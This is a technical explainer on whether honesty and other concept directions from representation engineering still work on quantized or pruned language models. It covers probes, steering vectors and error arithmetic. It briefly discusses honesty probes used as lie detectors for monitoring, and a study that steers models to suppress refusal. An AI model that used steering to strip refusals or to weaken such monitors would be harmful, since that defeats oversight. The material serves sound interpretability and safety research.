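# Whether concept directions found by representation engineering survive weight compression

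## Concept directions, pruning and quantization

Representation engineering locates a concept, such as honesty, in a language model's internal activity and changes the model's behavior by altering that activity. It usually produces a vector, a list of several thousand numbers giving the direction in which the activity differs when the concept is present. Weight compression makes a trained model smaller and cheaper to run. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning sets some weights to zero. A concept vector found in the original model can be used on a compressed copy, but the copy's internal activity is slightly different.

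### The residual stream

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector but computes something from it and adds the result:

h (after the layer) = h (before the layer) + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from earlier token positions. The MLP, or feed-forward part, works on each position separately. The residual stream is the running sum h at a given position. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, compare studying it to looking at a program's intermediate memory, since everything a later layer gets from an earlier one passes through this vector.

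Compression changes a model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training. A concept direction is a vector in the space of activations, the numbers the model computes from those weights for each input, including the residual stream. Each direction belongs to a site, meaning a layer and a token position, because the same concept can have different directions at different layers.

The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that concepts correspond to directions. In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) find much better support for the weak version of the hypothesis, that some features are linear, than for the strong version, that all of them are. For example, models trained on game records can encode the state of the board in a highly non-linear way.

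### Finding a direction

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) introduced the method under its present name in *Representation Engineering*, building on earlier work that steered models by adding difference vectors to their activations. They began with prompts that differed, as far as possible, only in the concept. For honesty, they placed each of a set of true statements after an instruction to "pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", and again after the same instruction with "a dishonest person". The statement is identical in both versions, so a consistent difference in activations should come from the instruction. For power-seeking, the paired instructions described an ambitious, power-seeking person and a docile, power-averse one.

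The experimenter then runs each prompt through the model and saves the residual stream at a chosen layer, usually at the last token. For behaviors such as honesty, which a model has to keep up while it writes, Zou and colleagues cut each statement off after every token and saved the activation at each cut. A few dozen pairs are often enough, and they give 5 to 128 as the typical range.

The last step boils the two sets of activations down to one vector. The simplest way is the difference of means:

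v = mean of h over examples with the concept − mean of h over examples without it

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, with honest examples averaging (4, 5) and dishonest ones (1, 1). The direction would be the difference, (3, 4), which has length 5. Scaled to length 1, it would be (0.6, 0.8).

Zou and colleagues mostly used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the axis along which a set of vectors varies most. They shuffled the order of the activations in each pair, subtracted one from the other, scaled the difference to length 1, and ran PCA on all the differences. The shuffling matters because PCA starts by subtracting the average of its inputs. If every difference ran from dishonest to honest, that step would remove the component they share. With the order mixed, the differences spread in both directions along one axis, which the first principal component follows.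 PCA doesn't determine which way the vector should point along this axis, so they used the labels of the examples to choose. The axis of greatest variation need not be the axis of the concept, an objection that Wehner and colleagues take from later work.

A third option is a probe, a small classifier trained to tell the two sets of activations apart. With logistic regression the probe estimates

P(concept present) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

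and training adjusts the vector w and the number b until these probabilities match the labels as well as they can. The vector w then serves as the concept direction.

These methods can produce different vectors from the same data, and the best vector for reading a concept may be a poor one for steering the model. Zou and colleagues compared five of the methods on utility, the pleasantness of a described situation, in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model. The logistic-regression vector classified situations most accurately, but strengthening or suppressing it hardly changed what the model wrote. The difference of means did best overall across classification, steering and removal. Logistic regression may have steered poorly because a probe can use any pattern that separates the two sets, including patterns that the model's later computation does not depend on.

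### Reading, steering and ablation

To read a concept, one projects an activation onto the direction with a dot product:

score = h · v

A high score counts as evidence that the concept is present, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model generates text:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the concept. Directional ablation takes out whatever part of the activation lies along the direction and leaves the rest alone:

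h′ = h − ((h · v) / ‖v‖²) v

In the two-dimensional example, with v = (0.6, 0.8), an activation of (2, 1) has a score of 2. Steering with α = 5 moves it to (5, 5). Ablation moves it to (0.8, −0.6), which has a score of 0. The length of v doesn't affect ablation, because the formula divides it out, but doubling v has the same effect on steering as doubling α. Methods differ in whether they alter one layer or many, and in whether they act on every token or only the last token of the prompt. Some also rescale the steered activation to a normal length, because steering too strongly degrades the generated text.

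Zou and colleagues could use these tools to tell held-out examples of instructed honesty from instructed dishonesty more than 90% of the time. Summing the scores over the middle layers gave them a rough lie detector, although it also gave high scores when a model only discussed the consequences of lying. Adding the honesty vector raised the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 35.9% to 42.4%. A variant that recomputes the difference between an honest and a dishonest prompt for each input reached 54.0% but took more compute. They also extracted directions for power-seeking, but they lowered the models' power scores in text-based games by training small add-on matrices instead of adding a vector. All the models were at full precision, meaning their weights were in the 16- or 32-bit formats in which developers train and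 release them.

### Quantization

*GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) reports that the weights of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 take up 326 gigabytes at sixteen bits per weight, more than any single graphics processor of the time could hold. At four bits per weight, they would take up about a quarter of that space.

Quantization rounds weights to points on a grid. Four bits can represent sixteen values, and a simple symmetric scheme uses fifteen of them, the integers from −7 to 7. The step between neighboring grid points is the largest absolute weight in a group divided by 7. For a group with the weights 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.04, the step is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1.

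| Original weight | Weight ÷ step | Stored integer | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.33 | −3.3 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.03 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

Small errors in the weights can noticeably change a layer's output, because the layer multiplies its weights by its inputs and adds up the products. For the inputs 1, 2, −1 and 10, the original weights give an output of 0.32 and the restored ones give 0.00. Nearly all of this difference comes from the smallest weight, whose error is multiplied by the largest input. Outliers among the weights cause a different problem. If the first weight had been 7.0, the step would have been 1.0, and the other three weights would all have become zero. Most methods therefore divide the weights into small groups, each with its own step.

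INT8 quantization uses the same kind of grid with the integers from −127 to 127. In the example, no error could then exceed 0.003. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known version, which converts a layer's inputs to 8 bits as well as its weights. The paper reports that in models above roughly 6.7 billion parameters, a few activation dimensions take extreme values, which make the grid too coarse for the other values. The method computes those dimensions, about 0.1% of the total, in 16 bits and the rest in 8. For a 13-billion-parameter model, plain 8-bit rounding raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 12.45 to 19.08. Handling the outlier dimensions separately kept it at 12.45.

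NF4, short for 4-bit NormalFloat, keeps the sixteen values but spaces them unevenly. Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve around zero, so *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) places the grid points so that each should receive an equal share of the weights. On a scale from −1 to 1, the first point above zero is at 0.08, while the last two are at 0.72 and 1. Each block of 64 weights has its own scale, and the software turns the weights back into 16-bit numbers before multiplying. On the four example weights, NF4 restores 0.04 as 0.056 instead of 0, but gives a slightly worse −0.37 in place of −0.33. The output for the same inputs is 0.41, which is closer to the true 0.32 than the even grid's output.

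LLM.int8() and NF4 need nothing but the weights in order to prepare a compressed model. GPTQ and AWQ also need calibration data, a small sample of text that shows what inputs each layer receives. GPTQ tries to preserve the layer's output, not the weights themselves. If W is the original weight matrix, Ŵ the quantized one and X the inputs from the calibration text, it looks for the Ŵ that minimizes

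‖WX − ŴX‖²

GPTQ quantizes a weight matrix column by column. After rounding each column, it adjusts the remaining columns to cancel as much of the resulting output error as possible. The size of each adjustment depends on how strongly the inputs vary together, as measured by the matrix XXᵀ. Frantar and colleagues quantized models of about 175 billion parameters to three or four bits per weight in around four GPU hours, with little increase in perplexity. *REAL-Q* (2026) still calls this the dominant pipeline for quantizing a trained model layer by layer.

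Activation-aware weight quantization (AWQ) protects the weights applied to large inputs, without the step-by-step correction. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) multiplies these weights by a factor before rounding and divides the matching inputs by the same factor, which changes nothing in exact arithmetic but reduces the rounding error. In the example, doubling the weight of 0.04 gives 0.08, which rounds to 0.1 instead of 0. Multiplied by the halved input of 5, it contributes 0.5 to the output, compared with a true contribution of 0.4 and a contribution of 0 under plain rounding. At three bits, plain rounding raised the perplexity of the 6.7-billion-parameter model OPT from 10.86 to 23.54, while AWQ raised it to only 11.39. Lin and colleagues also argue that GPTQ can overfit its calibration text and so distort what the model has learned about other kinds of text. They consider this risk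 smaller for AWQ because it uses only average input sizes from the sample.

A two-bit grid has four points, too few to round weights one at a time with good results. *Extreme Compression of Large Language Models via Additive Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents AQLM, a method that encodes several neighboring weights together. AQLM learns codebooks, which are lists of short vectors, and represents each group of weights as a sum of codebook entries. With one codebook of 65,536 entries, a 16-bit index can represent eight weights, using two bits per weight. Like GPTQ, AQLM chooses its codes to preserve a layer's outputs on calibration text. It then tunes the codebooks over several layers at once. According to Egiazarian and colleagues, before AQLM, a smaller model quantized to three or four bits was a better choice than a larger model at two bits when memory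 was this limited. *Bielik-Q2-Sharp* (2026) reports using AQLM to compress an 11-billion-parameter Polish model to 3.62 gigabytes, about a sixth of its original size, in about 38 hours on one GPU.

### Pruning

Pruning removes weights outright. Its sparsity is the share of weights it sets to zero. Magnitude pruning, the older rule, removes the weights closest to zero. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, proposed an alternative called Wanda, which multiplies the size of each weight by the norm of the input it acts on:

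score of weight (i, j) = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖

Here ‖Xⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares of input j over a calibration sample. Wanda then removes the lowest-scoring weights within each row of the matrix, where each row corresponds to one output. In the table, a layer with four inputs and two outputs is to lose half its weights.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input norm | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
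| Weights of output 1 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Wanda scores | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Weights of output 2 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Wanda scores | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

In the first row, magnitude pruning removes 0.3 and 0.1, while Wanda removes −0.5 and 0.3. In the second row, magnitude pruning removes −0.2 and 0.4, while Wanda removes −0.2 and 0.6. For an input equal to the norms, (1, 1, 2, 10), the unpruned layer outputs 2.0 and 6.0. The outputs are 0.4 and 2.2 after magnitude pruning, and 1.9 and 5.6 after Wanda.

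The example is exaggerated, but real models do have some input dimensions about a hundred times larger than the typical one, and the choice of pruning rule matters in practice. Sun and colleagues found that at 50% sparsity, the mean accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 46.9% under magnitude pruning and to 54.2% under Wanda. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 lost about six points under magnitude pruning and almost nothing under Wanda, so larger models seem to have more weights that can be removed with little loss of accuracy. Wanda leaves the remaining weights unchanged, while SparseGPT, a relative of GPTQ, adjusts them to compensate for the missing ones. In these tests SparseGPT did about as well as Wanda but required much more computation.

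Both rules are usually unstructured, so the zeros may fall anywhere in the matrix. The matrix keeps its shape, and ordinary hardware gains little speed from scattered zeros. N:M sparsity is a compromise that allows at most N of every M consecutive weights to be nonzero. Some NVIDIA chips can exploit such a pattern, for instance two in four. Fully structured pruning deletes whole units, such as neurons, attention heads or layers, and leaves a smaller network. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes a Polish model made by structured pruning followed by distillation, in which the smaller network learns to imitate the larger one.

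Quantization and unstructured pruning normally keep the number of layers and the width of the residual stream, so a concept vector from the original model still fits the compressed one and can be applied at the same place. If structured pruning narrows the residual stream, the old vector no longer has the right number of entries, and if it removes layers, the old layer number may point to a different stage of the computation. Some pipelines multiply the weights by a rotation matrix before quantizing them, as *REAL-Q* does. If the rotation extends to the residual stream, the concept vector needs the same rotation before use.

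Compressed models are widely used. Lin and colleagues list tools and services that have adopted AWQ, including Hugging Face's Transformers library, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, vLLM, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's SageMaker, and *On-Device Qwen2.5* (2025) describes using AWQ to fit a Qwen model onto a small edge-computing board. Developers choose among compression methods mainly by perplexity and task accuracy, neither of which measures where honest and dishonest activations lie relative to each other after compression. Research on concept directions mostly uses the full-precision weights. Someone who extracts an honesty vector from the released 16-bit model and uses it to monitor or steer a 4-bit copy on a server is therefore assuming that both models separate honesty from dishonesty along nearly the same direction.

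## What it means for a direction to survive

Instead of keeping the vector from the original model, one can extract a new one from the compressed copy. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, a study of steering models away from toxic text, calls the old kind transferred and the new kind refitted. The same terms apply to probes. To say that a direction survives compression can mean at least six different things:

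| Claim | What must hold in the compressed model |
|---|---|
| Same direction | The refitted direction points nearly the same way as the original |
| Refitted probe reads | A probe trained on the compressed model's activations recognizes the concept |
| Transferred probe reads | The original probe recognizes the concept at its old threshold |
| Refitted vector steers | A newly extracted vector changes behavior as intended |
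| Transferred vector steers | The original vector changes behavior as intended |
| Steering costs no more | The same change in behavior takes no more away from the model's other abilities than before |

Which claim matters depends on the purpose. A working probe refitted on the compressed model is enough to show that the model still encodes honesty somewhere. But a company that wants to use its existing lie detector on a new 4-bit copy needs the probe to work without refitting.

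### Reading a concept

Suppose a probe for dishonesty gives honest statements an average score of −1 and dishonest ones an average of +1. Each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the probe flags any statement that scores above 0. Compression then adds 0.8 to every score.

| | Original model | Compressed, threshold 0 | Compressed, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
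| Average score, honest | −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Average score, dishonest | +1 | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| Honest statements flagged | 2% | 34% | 2% |
| Dishonest statements missed | 2% | 0.02% | 2% |
| Chance that a dishonest statement outscores an honest one | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The last row shows the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), a common measure of probe quality. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the examples, so shifting every score by the same amount leaves it unchanged. The shift can still cause enough false alarms to make the detector useless. Among 1,000 statements, ten of them dishonest, the detector would wrongly flag about 23 honest ones before compression and about 341 after.

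Compression causes a shift like this if it adds the same vector δ to every activation, since every score h · v then changes by δ · v. The difference of means does not change, because δ appears in both means and cancels. The refitted direction is therefore identical to the original, and a refitted probe works as well as before. Only the transferred probe fails, and moving its threshold fixes it.

Other changes cause errors that a new threshold can't fix. If the two averages stay at −1 and +1 but the standard deviation grows from 0.5 to 2, the difference of means is again the same, but the probe flags 31% of honest statements and misses 31% of dishonest ones. The AUROC falls to 76%. Compression could also move the whole distinction from one axis of the activation space to a perpendicular one. A refitted probe would then read the concept perfectly, while the original probe would perform no better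 than chance.

### What a cosine measures

Most comparisons of directions use cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by both their lengths:

cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

If both vectors have length 1, the cosine is also the component of one along the other. The perpendicular component has length √(1 − cos² θ).

| Cosine | Angle | Part along the other vector | Sideways part |
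|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 0.945 | 19° | 0.945 | 0.33 |
| 0.35 | 70° | 0.35 | 0.94 |

A high cosine makes the difference between two directions look smaller than it is. If two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.945, steering along one with α = 10 would move the activation 9.45 units along the other and about 3.3 units perpendicular to it.

A low cosine can also be misleading, because unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The cosine of two random vectors in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. For a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 1/64, or 0.016. About 95% of random pairs therefore have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03, so a cosine of 0.35 is far larger than chance would explain.

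But real activations don't spread evenly over all the dimensions. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that activations from Llama-3.1-8B varied noticeably in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. They used 200 prompts, which can't span more than 200 dimensions, so the true number is probably higher. If concept directions lay in a 60-dimensional space, the cosines between random pairs would have a standard deviation of 0.13, and a cosine of 0.25 would be unremarkable. The directions of unrelated concepts in the same model are therefore a better baseline than random vectors.

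### Steering and its cost

A steering vector works only if the later layers respond to it. For small α, the change in any output score, such as the model's preference for an honest answer over a dishonest one, is approximately

change in score ≈ α (g · v)

where g is the gradient, which gives the sensitivity of the score to each dimension of the activation. Compression can change v, g or both. Suppose that v = (1, 0) and g = (1, 0) in the original model, so that steering with α = 1 raises the score by 1. If compression leaves v alone but reduces g to (0.3, 0), the refitted vector has a cosine of 1 with the original and a probe reads the concept as before, but steering has lost 70% of its effect. If both v and g turn to (0, 1), a refitted vector steers at full strength while the transferred one does nothing. Cosine also ignores length, so it would not reveal that a refitted vector was half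 as long as the original and needed twice the α.

Even at full precision, a probe direction that separates two classes well may not steer well, as the comparison by Zou and colleagues showed. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, also found that logistic-regression probes separated the two classes almost completely on datasets where steering was unreliable. However, Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations that trained the probes, which weakens the result because a linear classifier in 4,096 dimensions can separate almost any 1,000 points, whatever their labels.

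The claim about cost needs a fair comparison. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, define the cost of steering as

cost = accuracy without steering − accuracy at strength α*

where α* is the strength at which steering produces a chosen amount of behavioral change. Using the same α in both models would be misleading, because a compressed model may respond more or less strongly to it. Suppose a model answers 60% of math problems correctly without steering and 57% with it, while its compressed copy answers 45% and 42%. Compression has cost 15 points, but steering costs 3 points in each model, so its price has not gone up. Bhandari and Wade observed a large loss of the same kind in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Converting it to NF4 lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 54.5% to 36.5% before any steering, although the refitted vectors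 in their study all had cosines of at least 0.945 with the originals.

Steering can have side effects other than lower accuracy. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered three models to suppress refusal, hallucination or bias and measured the effects on other behavior. Suppressing refusal often worsened the models' moral judgments, by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted their political views by between 25% to the right and 28% to the left, depending on the model. A compressed model with such side effects may be no worse than the original, so a test of survival has to measure them in both.

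### Re-extraction noise

A direction changes somewhat whenever one extracts it from new examples, even if the model stays the same. This variation gives a baseline for judging the effect of compression. A 10-degree rotation after compression means little if new examples alone would rotate the original direction by 20 degrees.

Simple arithmetic shows how the noise depends on the number of examples. Treat the activation difference of each prompt pair as a shared part s plus a random part, and let r be the average squared length of the random part divided by the squared length of s. Averaging over n pairs divides the squared length of the random part by n. If random parts are nearly perpendicular to s and to one another, as they usually are in many dimensions, two directions from separate sets of n pairs have a cosine of about

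1 / (1 + r/n)

If the random part is typically twice as long as the shared part, r is 4 and the expected cosine is 0.83 with 20 pairs, 0.96 with 100 and 0.99 with 400.

Extracting a vector again from different examples changes it, especially when there are few examples. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) extracted vectors for 36 behaviors from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model. Vectors for the same behavior varied widely when extracted from 5 to 30 examples, but had cosines above 0.99 with 200 to 500. Braun later compared vectors from small random subsets with one from 500 pairs. For most behaviors, the cosine passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. Vectors from a fresh sample would agree less, because these subsets came from the same 500 pairs. With the usual 5 to 128 pairs, re-extraction alone can therefore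 turn a vector by 18 degrees or more.

Using the same prompts in both models removes most of this noise, since an unusual prompt pulls both directions the same way. The remaining difference is due to compression, but it may still be small compared with the change new prompts would cause. Makarov made this comparison for steering maps, which combine several vectors, in two models of about 2 billion parameters. Refitting the maps on the NF4 models moved their average push two to four times as far as refitting them at full precision on random 80% subsets of the data. Those subsets overlap heavily, though, so they understate the noise. If each of N data points has variance s², the mean of an 80% subset differs from the full mean with variance 0.25 s²/N, while the means of two independent samples of N points differ with variance 2 s²/N, which is eight times as much. Independent samples would therefore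 move the mean √8, or about 2.8, times as far. Compared with independent samples, the NF4 shift was at most about 1.5 times the noise. The INT8 shift was no larger than the noise from the overlapping subsets.

### Unreliable steering at full precision

Steering in a compressed model has to be compared with steering in the original model, where it often works poorly. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested two chat models at full precision on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they steered the model at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the logit of the wanted answer minus that of the unwanted one. A logit is a raw score that the model later turns into a probability. They measured the effect of steering as the slope of the difference in logits against the strength. The effect varied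 greatly between questions, and in several datasets it was negative for almost half of them, meaning that the vector pushed the model away from the intended answer on those questions.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the wanted answer was labeled A, others when it was B, and most worked better toward "Yes" than toward "No". This happened even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the training data. How well a behavior could be steered depended more on the dataset than on the model. Steering effects in the 7-billion-parameter Llama and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen had a rank correlation of 0.77.

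Braun and colleagues found much the same on their 36 behaviors. Steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. The average effect can therefore hide large changes on individual questions. If a vector steers 35 of 100 questions the wrong way in both the original and the compressed model, they may not be the same 35, which only a question-by-question comparison would reveal. If the vector never controlled a behavior in the original model, there is no steering effect that could survive compression.

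The geometry of the activations may help to predict which vectors will keep working, but it can't replace a steering test on the compressed model. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the differences from individual prompt pairs pointed the same way, and when the two classes lay far apart along the vector relative to their spread. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviors and found no meaningful relationship between the distance separating the class averages and the success of steering. The two results are compatible, because classes with distant averages can still overlap if their spread is large. The studies also tested steering differently. One used answers to multiple-choice questions, and the other used the expression of a trait in the model's responses.

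### Different vectors with similar effects

A low cosine need not mean that control is lost, because a model can respond to two quite different vectors in much the same way. In the small example with g = (1, 0), the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 3) have a cosine of only 0.32 but raise the score equally, because the second dimension has no effect on the later layers. Venkatesh and Kurapath make this argument for the full set of output logits. Steering along a vector v with strength α changes the logits by about αJv, where J is the matrix of their sensitivities to the steered activations. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero v₀, adding any multiple of v₀ to v leaves the effect unchanged, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as v. The argument holds only for small changes. Since J differs from prompt to prompt, it also requires a v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0 on every prompt that matters.

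Venkatesh and Kurapath extracted two vectors for each of five traits, one by difference of means and one by PCA, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but when classifiers scored the steered text for the intended trait, the average scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations in every case. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors had a cosine of −0.54 and the scores differed by 0.19 standard deviations. Neither vector may have had much effect in that case, since two vectors that point partly in opposite directions should otherwise tend to push the text in opposite directions.

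Braun and colleagues offer evidence that doesn't depend on PCA. They built vectors for the same behavior from seven types of prompt, varying whether the prompt included an instruction, worked examples or the answer itself. Cosines between vectors from different prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet no type produced vectors that steered clearly better than the others. A refitted vector with a cosine of 0.35 to the original could therefore still control the behavior, but only steering with it would show whether it does.

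Two steering vectors can have the same effect on the intended trait but different effects on the rest of the model's output. Venkatesh and Kurapath added a perpendicular vector of the same length to each steering vector. This shifted the next-token logits by 54% to 105% as much as the original steering had, mostly in ways that the trait classifiers were not built to detect. When they steered on the same kind of prompts that they had used for extraction, adding a perpendicular vector also changed the scores for truthfulness and agreeableness by about 0.7 standard deviations. They attribute this to noisy classifiers, but a real effect on these traits would change the scores in the same way.

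A high cosine does not guarantee control, because later layers may be more sensitive to the error in a vector than to the concept. A transferred vector with a cosine of 0.99 to the intended direction is about 8 degrees off, and at unit length its sideways part is 0.14. If the later layers are five times as sensitive to that sideways direction as to the concept, the sideways part contributes 0.7 to the output, against 0.99 from the intended part. The side effect would then be more than two thirds as large as the intended effect.

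## How errors in the weights reach a direction

Compression replaces a weight matrix W with W + E. In quantization, E contains the rounding errors. In pruning, it contains the removed weights with their signs reversed. For an input x, the compressed layer computes

(W + E)x = Wx + Ex

so its output is off by Ex.

Only part of this error reaches a difference of means. Let d be the average input on examples with the concept minus the average input on examples without it. The layer's average outputs for the two classes differ by Wd before compression and by Wd + Ed afterwards, and any error that both classes share drops out. The same is true for a whole model with all its nonlinear steps. If compression changes the activations at a site by e₁ on average in one class and by e₀ in the other, the new direction is

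v′ = v + (e₁ − e₀)

In the earlier example, honest activations average (4, 5) and dishonest ones (1, 1), so v = (3, 4). If compression adds (0.7, 0.35) to the honest average and (0.3, 0.65) to the dishonest one, the new direction is (3.4, 3.7), which has a cosine of 0.995 with the old one. A transferred probe is affected more, because both averages rise by 0.7 along the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). A threshold halfway between them would have to move from 3.9 to 4.6.

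The two errors in this example differ by (0.4, −0.3), which is perpendicular to v and a tenth as long. When the change is perpendicular and r times as long as v, Pythagoras's theorem gives

cosine = 1 / √(1 + r²)

A change parallel to v affects only its length. Random errors are almost entirely perpendicular to v, so the formula should hold well for them.

### Error sizes for Gaussian weights

The simplest assumption is that E's entries are random and unrelated to d. Ed is then about as large relative to Wd as E is relative to W, so r is roughly ‖E‖/‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve, so we can estimate this ratio using Gaussian weights with a standard deviation of 1.

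A rounding error is about equally likely to fall anywhere within half a step of zero, so its root-mean-square size is step/√12. At 8 bits, the largest of the 4,096 weights in a row is typically about 3.8, so the step is 3.8/127 = 0.03 and the error is 0.009. On an evenly spaced 4-bit grid with blocks of 64 weights, the largest weight is about 2.6, so the step is 2.6/7 = 0.37 and the error is 0.11.

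Magnitude pruning at 50% sparsity removes every weight between −0.674 and 0.674, the middle half of the bell curve. With t = 0.674 and p the Gaussian density, the mean squared error is

∫ w² p(w) dw from −t to t = 0.5 − 2t · p(t) = 0.071

and its square root is 0.27.

| Compression | Error relative to the weights | Predicted cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit grid, one step per row | 0.9% | 0.99996 |
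| NF4, blocks of 64 | 9% | 0.996 |
| Even 4-bit grid, blocks of 64 | 11% | 0.994 |
| Magnitude pruning, 50% sparsity | 27% | 0.96 |
| Magnitude pruning, 75% sparsity | 53% | 0.85 |

The pruning rows need a different formula because pruning errors are not perpendicular to the weights. Removing weights also shortens the output, and the cosine is √(1 − r²).

In *Pruning vs Quantization* (2023), Kuzmin, Nagel and colleagues calculated signal-to-noise ratios for the same kind of weights. They found 19.1 decibels for a 4-bit grid, which corresponds to an error of 11%, and 5.6 decibels for 75% pruning, which corresponds to an error of about 52%. The two settings take up the same space if we ignore the storage needed to record which weights were removed, so pruning causes nearly five times the error for the same reduction in size.

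Real weights include outliers, which stretch the grid but hardly affect magnitude pruning. Blumenberg, Graave and Fingscheidt (2025) found in *Improving Block-Wise LLM Quantization by 4-bit Block-Wise Optimal Float (BOF4)* that larger blocks also stretch the grid, because a larger block usually has a larger maximum. If a whole row of 4,096 weights shared one step size, the even 4-bit grid's error would be 16% instead of 11%. Wanda needs a separate estimate, because its weight error is larger than that of magnitude pruning even where its output error is smaller. Measured rotations of features in pruned models are a better guide to Wanda than this table.

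### Predicted and measured shifts

In Makarov's two small models, INT8 quantization moved the average activations of toxic and non-toxic comments by 2–3% of their length, and NF4 moved them by 7–11%. The INT8 figure is higher than the predicted 0.9%, partly because LLM.int8() also rounds most of each layer's inputs. The NF4 figure is close to the predicted 9%, but this is partly luck, because errors from many layers add up while averaging over the words of each comment cancels some of them.

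Under NF4, the difference of means moved by 11–13%, and its cosine with the original was 0.993–0.996. By the formula, those cosines imply a perpendicular change of 9–12%, so the movement was mostly a change in direction, with some change in length. Under INT8, the cosine was at least 0.9998, which implies a perpendicular change of at most 2%. If the difference of means was much shorter than the averages themselves, as is common, the shared errors must have largely canceled. For example, if it were a tenth as long, a 12% change in it would equal only 1.2% of an average activation, although the activations moved by 7–11%.

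Bhandari and Wade found larger rotations in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their cosines of 0.989–0.998 for INT8 imply perpendicular changes of 6–15%, and their cosines of 0.945–0.990 for NF4 imply changes of 14–35%. Rounded inputs can't explain the INT8 result, since Bhandari and Wade describe their quantization as affecting only the weights. Averaging may partly explain the difference, since Makarov used 2,000 comments per class and averaged over the words in each, which would remove much of the error that varies between examples. Whatever the cause, the Gaussian estimate is too optimistic for some models and prompts.

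### Errors that depend on the input

The estimate treats E as unrelated to the inputs, but real inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) points out that a layer's output error matches its relative weight error only when the inputs vary equally in all directions. A concept direction depends on Ed for a single vector d, and Ed could be far smaller or larger than the average error.

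Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, split the signal-to-noise ratio of each output of a layer, in decibels, into three terms:

signal-to-noise ratio = M + S − N

M compares the size of the original weights with the size of their errors. S measures how strongly the inputs line up with the weights, and N how strongly they line up with the errors. Zhou and colleagues used GPTQ to compress the weights to three bits, then compared ordinary text, commonsense questions and GSM8K math problems. M was the same for all three because the weights and their errors were the same. The math problems had the lowest ratio, mainly because their activations lined up more with the errors.

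The directions of two concepts in the same compressed model should therefore rotate by different amounts. The differences should be clearer at three bits than at four, because the error from rounding Gaussian weights to an evenly spaced grid rises from 11% to about 25%. Task scores also fall more at three bits. At four bits, Llama-3-8B kept at least 90% of its above-chance performance under every method Zhou and colleagues tried. At three bits, it kept 39% with plain rounding, 68% with GPTQ and 73% with AWQ. However, Zhou and colleagues compared tasks, not concept directions.

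### Accumulation over layers

A direction extracted halfway through a model contains errors from every earlier layer. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) notes that the variances of independent errors add, while a bias that repeats in every layer keeps growing with depth. Over 16 layers, independent errors of length 1 sum to a length of about 4, while identical errors sum to 16. The residual stream also grows, so if the layers' contributions are as independent of one another as their errors, the relative error stays the same as in a single layer.

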